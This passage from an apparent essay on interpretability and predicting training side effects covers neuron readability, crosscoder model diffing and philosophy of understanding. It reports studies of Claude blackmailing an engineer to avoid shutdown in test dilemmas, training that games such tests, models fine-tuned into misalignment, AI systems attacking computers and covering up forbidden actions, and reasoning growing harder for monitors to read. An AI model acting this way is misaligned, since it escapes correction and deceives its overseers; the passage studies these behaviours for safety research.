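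The method may underestimate large changes because steering stops producing coherent text before it can reproduce them. With the Reagan data, steering strengths of 1 and 2 raised the preference to between 15% and 21%, but by a strength of 3 the model was writing repetitive nonsense. Fine-tuning can change the weights in many small steps while keeping the text fluent.

The strength is also hard to choose. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. An engineer who hasn't yet trained the model doesn't know which result is best, so the method would probably do worse in real use.

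The method did find changes that a keyword search of the data and a reading by GPT-4o both missed. It took about 450 seconds to make the panda prediction for Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, so it could help engineers decide which datasets to test first. But engineers still have to think of a possible change, such as the one involving pandas, before they can check for it.

### When training carries over as intended

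Engineers also depend on training to change behaviour outside the training data, since they can't write an example for every situation. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic were trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs.

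The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice.

| Training data | Amount | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
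| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the tests much less than the other data did, but training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check of Claude's behaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas brought no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider the test-like training risky because it improves the score on a test without much reducing the problem the test is meant to detect.

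The same thing seems to have happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those dilemmas.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

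Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. If so, documents explaining the constitution should help too, even without showing Claude how to act in a dilemma. They trained a model on such documents and on stories about AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers had used their hypothesis to predict correctly that a new kind of training would help, but not by how much.

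The researchers' explanation of the original problem is close to the persona account. They think Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. In line with this, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

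If fine-tuning builds on characters and values that a model has already learned, the same data should have different effects on models with different histories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. An engineer who wants to predict a dataset's effects may therefore need to know what the model learned earlier.

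It is still hard to explain why some of the training carried over. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions to conversations, along with descriptions of software tools that weren't useful there, and the model improved faster on the dilemmas. The model also learned the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. They have hypotheses about why, but write that gaps in their understanding limit their ability "to fully predict how the techniques will behave in new settings".

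## Reading a whole language model and comparing it before and after training

Engineers would have a much better chance of foreseeing the side effects of training if they knew what every part of a language model did and which parts the training had changed. Some researchers try to read a whole model by dividing it into parts and labelling each one. Others use model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning.

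### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent connection. The most famous example was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In Anthropic's small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater couldn't form any idea of what it did.

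The leading explanation was superposition. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in its activations and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two activations and has to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the products, and applying a relu. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The relu leaves the 1 unchanged and turns the negative sums into 0. Two activations can therefore represent three concepts, provided the concepts rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, each measures only 0.5, and if all three are present, the activations cancel out. Someone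 watching only the first activation would see it rise for A and fall for B and C, which would look arbitrary.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover A, B and C without knowing in advance what they are. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths z and, in one common design, sets all but the largest few to zero. Its decoder has a direction d for each feature, and rebuilds the activations as

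x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. But they are now studying a second network, which only approximates the first.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

Cammarata helped make the case for superposition but now thinks the field misread it. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now writes that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

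The cat-and-car neuron is part of the same early evidence. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as one concept that expanded to include related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The best evidence comes from retraining the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata kept its size and training data the same but added later improvements to the architecture, and the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller versions differed only in having broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is a serious problem for superposition as an explanation of this model, because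 a shortage of neurons should have forced the smaller versions to mix unrelated concepts and made them harder to interpret. However, an image classifier has far less to represent than a language model.

The estimate for language models is rougher. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

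These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One audit tool wrongly assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the number as a rough guide. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models, tools and criteria have changed since.

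A more basic difficulty is that people can find some connection between almost any two things, even "iy" and "do it yourself". So a description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then gave each description to another model and tested it in three ways:

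- The model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time in tests against random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation word by word where the neuron fires strongly. Switching a neuron off damages the network's predictions, and using the estimates instead undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone.
- Working from descriptions, it was possible to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

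The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a random passage is unlikely to be about anything close to the neuron's subject. The second is much better evidence because it checks the description against the network's own output. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two largely unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", but an automated description based only on when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

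Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find out what a neuron adds. The lens has a matrix for each layer that translates that layer's activations into words. Researchers compute it by averaging gradients over many positions in text, but some positions give very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that works mostly by discarding those positions.

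Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept in one context and a different one in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. That would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

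### How much a set of labels explains

Even perfect labels wouldn't explain the computation, because an explanation also has to cover how strongly the units affect one another. In the exclusive-or network, one hidden unit responds when at least one input is 1 and the other responds when both are. Those labels are correct whether v2 is −2 or −1.5, but the output for (1,1) is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

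Researchers have begun some of this work. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

The number of neurons is a harder obstacle to overcome. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Within the chosen experts, they kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 activations, or 7.8%, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But they left unchanged a shared group of neurons that runs on every token. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong,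 including that group raises the share of activations kept to about 18%.

The reply also reports how many neurons 23 open models need to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Range of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
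| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each label took ten words, a list of what these neurons do for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would be nearly three million words long, and the list would still leave out how they interact. Many questions need far less, since a circuit for one answer can omit most of what the model is doing. But the total suggests that a model with perfectly readable neurons could still be opaque because of its size, as Søgaard's argument implies.

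### How a crosscoder compares two models

An engineer worried about one training run doesn't need labels for everything, only for what changed. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to a pair of models, A and B, that read the same text:

1. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a strength for every feature on a shared list.
2. The crosscoder averages the two sets of strengths and keeps only the largest.
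3. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the strengths that remain.

Every feature therefore has two directions, one in each model. Its score is the length of its direction in A divided by the sum of the two lengths, so a feature with length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. A score near 1 means the feature is specific to A, a score near 0 means it is specific to B, and a score of 0.5 means the two models share it equally.

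Training a crosscoder favours shared features, because a single shared feature reduces the error in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, when they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average score of only 0.89. Their modified crosscoder reserves some features for each model and fixes those features' directions in the other model at zero.

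The modified crosscoder found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering Qwen with its feature increased or decreased its censorship of sensitive topics in China. Adding Llama's feature made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no effect the researchers could interpret. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hadn't specified any of these subjects in advance.

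Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The modified crosscoder found more of the 102 than the standard one, but usually with more false alarms. The researchers argue that this is acceptable for a safety check, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one.

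The trade-off gets worse as the list of features gets longer. With 131,072 features and 5% set aside as exclusive, an auditor would have thousands of candidates to check. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before its release. Even if it had, someone would still have needed to pick out the right feature and persuade OpenAI to act on it.

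### Finding what narrow fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset is harder to study this way because it may change the activations only slightly. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) before fine-tuning and (3.2, 4) afterwards. A crosscoder that ignores the change and reconstructs the second activation as (3, 4) has a squared error of 0.04, which is about 0.15% of the squared length of (3.2, 4). It can reduce its total error much more by using its limited number of active features to represent patterns that occur often in both models.

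*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second error for the crosscoder's prediction of the difference between the two models, which is (0.2, 0) here. A crosscoder that ignores the change gets this whole difference wrong. The method also excludes shared features from this prediction, so other features have to account for the change.

To make the differences easier to find, they had the original and the fine-tuned model each answer 100,000 general prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then ran both models on all the answers. By default they also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data where they had it, though leaving it out made little difference.

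Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 models with 1 to 9 billion weights, which researchers had fine-tuned to have particular quirks. Some treated false claims as true, some were emergently misaligned, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference through training on lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and steered with them on unrelated prompts such as "What is on your mind?" They also steered the original model, to see whether steering could bring out the behaviour without fine-tuning.

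The features they found changed the behaviour in question for all 10 models. In the misaligned models, one feature responded to manipulation, sexual role play and risky investments, and another to apologies and refusals. The model trained on numbers had a feature for cats combined with numbers. The method did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders. It did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no learned dictionary but relies on an AI agent to probe the model.

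These conditions are favourable because researchers had deliberately given each model a quirk, so Kassem and colleagues could recognise the right feature. An engineer checking an ordinary update wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Steering also shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not how the model produces it without steering.

If neurons are readable, engineers may not always need a crosscoder. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so each of its neurons has an obvious counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared these pairs and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which fits the idea that narrow training strengthens personas the model had learned earlier. This method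 wouldn't work for comparing Llama with Qwen, because their neurons don't correspond.

All of these methods need the finished model. They could let a company find a side effect after training and before release, which would have been an improvement in the goblin case, but they don't predict how training on a dataset will change a model.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

Neuroscientists once showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods for studying neural networks have the same problem. These methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of a network that has random weights and so has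 learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders fitted to trained language models of many sizes with sparse autoencoders fitted to randomised versions of those models. In many settings, the two groups had about the same interpretability scores for their features and rebuilt the models' activations about equally well.

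Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to questions that have no single answer. They see the same weakness in causal tracing, which measures a well-defined effect but can't identify one layer as the place where a model stores a fact. Three of the four researchers had earlier helped find the 85 circuits for the exclusive-or function.

Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should also report how uncertain the explanation is. For example, if several circuits fit equally well, they should report all of them rather than only the one the program happened to find.

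Researchers should then run the same method on randomised networks. If B is the number of those networks, the chance of a score this good arising from random computation is roughly

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict from a layer's activations whether a film review is positive. At every layer, the probes did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still pick up words like "awful". In a test on parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies, so the remedy doesn't reject every result.

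With only 20 random copies, the trained model has to beat all of them to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Beating all 20 gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, and if a single copy does as well as the trained model, it rises to 0.095. The film-review result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing relevant, especially since the later layers did increasingly well compared with the random copies.

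The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job would be more informative if compared with the same estimate for a randomised model. This comparison matters less for the 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues, because a random network's predictions are already worthless, so switching off a neuron can't do much damage for a description to undo. For model diffing, a useful comparison might be a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. If the crosscoder found equally alarming features in that copy, an auditor would know to discount such features.

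### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into readable components and describe how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains the team's shift to safety work that could be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

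One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Lindsey also describes problems that had to be investigated before a full explanation was available. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators needed to know what had led to those decisions. Models' written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to their decisions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team also wants to predict the effects of training.

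Translating activations into text has proved easier than explaining the whole network. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its production models. A monitor can be useful without fully explaining the computation, as long as it detects signs of problems that don't appear in the model's output.

This doesn't necessarily count against Cammarata's essay, which had appeared less than two months earlier. Readable neurons would help with these narrower questions too. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But a fluent description of a model's activations can be wrong without looking wrong, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

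## Whether control of a network counts as understanding it

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to work that can be useful before anyone has fully explained a model. If someone can control a model without such an explanation, whether they also understand it depends partly on what "understand" means. Philosophers of science were arguing about this well before anyone edited a language model, and some of their first examples were computer simulations.

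### Control of a simulation nobody can follow

In 1990 Uzi Landman, a materials scientist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues published a simulation of a nickel tip touching a sheet of gold. They had built it on well-known physical laws, but the result amazed them. Gold atoms jumped to the tip, and when the researchers pulled the tip away, it drew out a tiny gold wire. Microscope experiments confirmed the effect some years later. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, argues that knowing the laws didn't let anyone foresee the wire, because the equations are too hard to solve for so many interacting particles.

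Lenhard thinks scientists can instead have what he calls pragmatic understanding, and another of Landman's simulations is an example. In it, lubricant molecules formed layers in a very narrow gap between two sliding surfaces, and this increased the friction. When the researchers made the gap oscillate, the layers became disordered and the friction fell. The researchers could intervene and get the result they wanted, although the simulation remained opaque to them. Lenhard writes that a researcher can also get "a feeling for a model's behavior" by varying the settings and watching what happens.

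Lenhard contrasts this with the physicist Richard Feynman's standard, that someone understands an equation if they can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. Landman's group had to run the simulation first. Many runs might teach a researcher to anticipate the next one, but this ability would come from experience with the model rather than insight into its equations. Lenhard grants that explanations based on theory are better, but thinks they may be out of reach in much of nanoscience.

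An engineer who raises the strength of activation steering until the text deteriorates works much as Landman did, but with two disadvantages. Landman's simulation used laws that physicists had tested elsewhere, and nobody has comparable laws for a language model's weights. Landman also wanted to change only one quantity, friction, which he could check after every adjustment. Ong and colleagues had to rate 67 behaviours to map the effects of steering, and could still have missed effects on behaviours they didn't rate.

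A feeling for a model can also be mistaken. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is. The researchers who tried to guess the side effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets did badly, but this isn't a fair test of Lenhard's view, because they had only read the data and the feeling he describes comes from experimenting.

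### What is opaque, and to whom

Lenhard took the term "epistemic opacity" from Paul Humphreys, who gives it a weaker and a stronger sense in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to knowing how it leads to its result. It is essentially opaque if the person couldn't know all of these things, given the limits of human abilities.

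Neither definition mentions control, so an engineer can control a process that is opaque in both senses. Whether a network is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant. If every weight is relevant, even the network that adds modulo 113 is essentially opaque, because nobody could keep track of all 227,000 or so weights. If the relevant elements are the five frequencies and how the layers combine them, researchers already know most of them. Humphreys allows for this kind of disagreement, since a step in a proof can matter to one reader and be trivial to another.

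He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg doubted that anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in so much data. A complete record of a network's multiplications would have the same problem.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that Humphreys puts too much weight on tracing a process step by step. Following one input through a program may reveal little about what the program does with others. Creel separates three kinds of transparency:

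- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the code.

A language model's designer has some of each. The designer can record the hardware, the inputs and every activation, which is much of what run transparency requires, but still not know what the data contains. When Google researchers generated images to show what their network recognised as a dumbbell, the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that the network's training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They noticed this only because they had generated the images,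 just as OpenAI had to search its own fine-tuning data for goblins.

Structural transparency is also incomplete. The designer can say how the code multiplies activations by weights, but not how much each neuron in a large network contributes to the result. On functional transparency, Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the network learns. The designer knows the first but generally not the second. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* argues that even designers with full access to training may not understand how a network learns.

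Creel thinks one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. Once Google's researchers knew that their network generated dumbbells with arms attached, they could add pictures of dumbbells without arms to the training data without finding out which neurons to change. They would be controlling the network by understanding its training data rather than the network itself.

### Explanation as a matter of range

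James Woodward's theory ties explanation much more closely to control. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that explanatory relationships are those that people could in principle use for manipulation and control. An explanation tells us how one thing would change if something else did. Nobody has to be able to make that change in practice, so Newton could explain the tides even though he couldn't move the moon.

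For Woodward, an intervention has to affect the outcome only through the variable being tested. Suppose someone wants to know whether a barometer's reading causes storms. Falling air pressure changes both, so seeing them change together doesn't show that the reading causes storms. But if a random device chooses the reading and someone fixes the needle there, storms will come and go regardless of what the barometer shows.

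Meta's comparison of chatbots meets this standard for heart reactions, because the chatbots differed in only one reward weight. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o gave the company control over the flattery but didn't show which change had caused it, because the rollback reversed every change at once. So even on Woodward's view, being able to control a behaviour doesn't always explain much about it.

An intervention can have side effects and still show what causes an outcome. In the exclusive-or network, changing v2 alters the output at both (1,1) and (1, 0.5), and v2 is the cause both times. An intervention is unreliable when it also changes another factor that affects the outcome being explained.

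Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, add that explanations can be deeper or shallower. An explanation must hold under at least some changes close to the actual situation, and it becomes deeper as it holds under more changes. "The car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal" is a real explanation, but a shallow one. Galileo's law of falling bodies is deeper, though it works only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws take account of a planet's mass and radius, so they also work on Mars.

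The exclusive-or network has a similar series of explanations:

1. Raising v2 by d raises f(1,1) by d. This is true for any d, but only while b is −1. If b is −1.25, the output rises by only 0.75d.
2. f(1,1) = 2·v1 + v2·(2 + b). This allows for changes to all three numbers, provided b stays above −2, but covers only one input.
3. f = v1·relu(x1 + x2) + v2·relu(x1 + x2 + b). This covers every input.

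The first rule is enough to reach a target at (1,1), and the third is a global explanation. On this view, control and explanation differ only in range, since each rule lets us answer more what-if questions than the one before.

But "range" can mean how many changes an explanation covers for a given outcome, which is Hitchcock and Woodward's main concern, or how many outcomes it covers. The third rule also covers more outcomes. Side effects are other outcomes, so an engineer might have a fairly deep explanation of why an edited model puts the Space Needle in Paris but no explanation of why an unrelated answer changed.

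Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that early versions of the theory seem to give no reason ever to prefer a high-level explanation to a very detailed one. For a language model, the most detailed account is the full set of weights and the program that runs them. With these, someone can find out how any change to the weights would affect an output by making the change and running the model. The designers already have this account, and no other could cover a wider range of changes.

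Designers lack an account that a person can use without running the model. This requirement is close to Feynman's standard, and range alone doesn't capture it.

### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists often use neural networks to study something else, such as disease. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding in these cases is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is used to study.

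Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but at first the model showed only how segregation could arise. It began to explain real neighbourhoods years later, when researchers found some evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours contribute to segregation.

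An engineer planning an edit wants instead to understand the network itself. Sullivan accepts that answering questions about how a model works requires knowing how it works, so her argument doesn't show that this engineer can do without an explanation. But her argument is relevant to the tools used to explain networks. A sparse autoencoder is a model of another network, and researchers can label its features clearly without good evidence that the network computes with them. One way to check whether it does is to compare the results with those from random networks.

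In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) asks whether scientists who rely on machine learning still control their work. Ratti's "epistemic control" requires more than engineers' local control over chosen outputs. It has two conditions, and a scientist can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the standards of the field. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist can follow how the system works in the field's own terms. A network that identifies cancer from a non-medical mark on a scan fails the tracking condition even if its answers are accurate.

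Ratti rejects Humphreys's view that opacity pushes people out of the centre of science, partly because opacity matters more for some goals than for others. In cancer genomics, biologists can't use a very complex network to explain the mechanism behind a tumour, but they can use it to sort tumours into types and check those types against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the training data and what counts as success, such as whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

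The point about goals seems right, and it applies to editing too, since an engineer who cares about only one answer can simply check that answer. The point about choices is less reassuring, because choices give people control over the result only as far as they can foresee their effects. OpenAI chose the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, yet the model produced unwanted references to goblins. Ratti accepts that control is partial and adds that the tools influence the goals, because opaque models encourage biologists to pursue classification and prediction instead of mechanisms.

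### When an edit works but has unforeseen side effects

An engineer might edit a model so that it answers "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The model gives the new answer even when the question is rephrased, and the engineer could have changed the answer to Tokyo just as easily. Later, someone finds that the model now gives the wrong city for a museum. This example leaves open whether the engineer partly understood the model or only had a skill for changing it.

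In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart treats some skills as a form of understanding. A person has pragmatic understanding of a system if they can manipulate it "robustly and successfully" to achieve their goals and deserve credit for having learned to do so. The ability must be learned, as when a specialist learns to find the tumour in an x-ray whose details anyone with good eyesight can see.

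By this standard, an engineer who has only run someone else's editing program understands little about the model, while one who has learned which edits tend to cause damage, and how to avoid them, understands more. The word "robustly" also makes the standard hard to meet, since methods that worked well for single edits ruined models after 1,000 edits.

If the engineer's control counts as partial understanding, it covers very little. The engineer knew how to set one answer, but setting it did not show that the edit had left the answer about the museum unchanged. An edit can also succeed even if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, ROME's edits worked although causal tracing was a poor guide to where to make them.

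Those who call it skill without understanding have to concede that the engineer wasn't just lucky, because the engineer could predict how the answer would change with the chosen target. Any full explanation of the model would have to agree with that prediction. They also have to say how much foresight understanding requires. If a single surprise rules out understanding, people understand very little of what they build. For example, an engineer can read most of the tractor controller that Fable wrote, but it still drifted sideways on a slope because Fable had designed it for flat ground. If understanding allows for some surprises, the disagreement is again about the range of cases the engineer must be able to predict.

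Their better argument is about how the engineer gets results. Someone who opens a combination lock by trying every number will always succeed, but can't say beforehand which number will work. Gradient descent is much better informed, since each slope gives correct information about a small change. But the engineer still has to run the edited model to find out how the edit affected the museum example. Lenhard could accept all of this and still call the ability understanding, because he never claimed that it met Feynman's standard.

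Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, offers a way to keep both points by judging understanding on two scales: how accurately a person represents something, and what that person can do as a result. The engineer would score well on ability for the Space Needle but poorly on accuracy for the model as a whole. A company deciding whether to release the edited model would learn more by asking the engineer to write down which other answers will change, then running the model to check.
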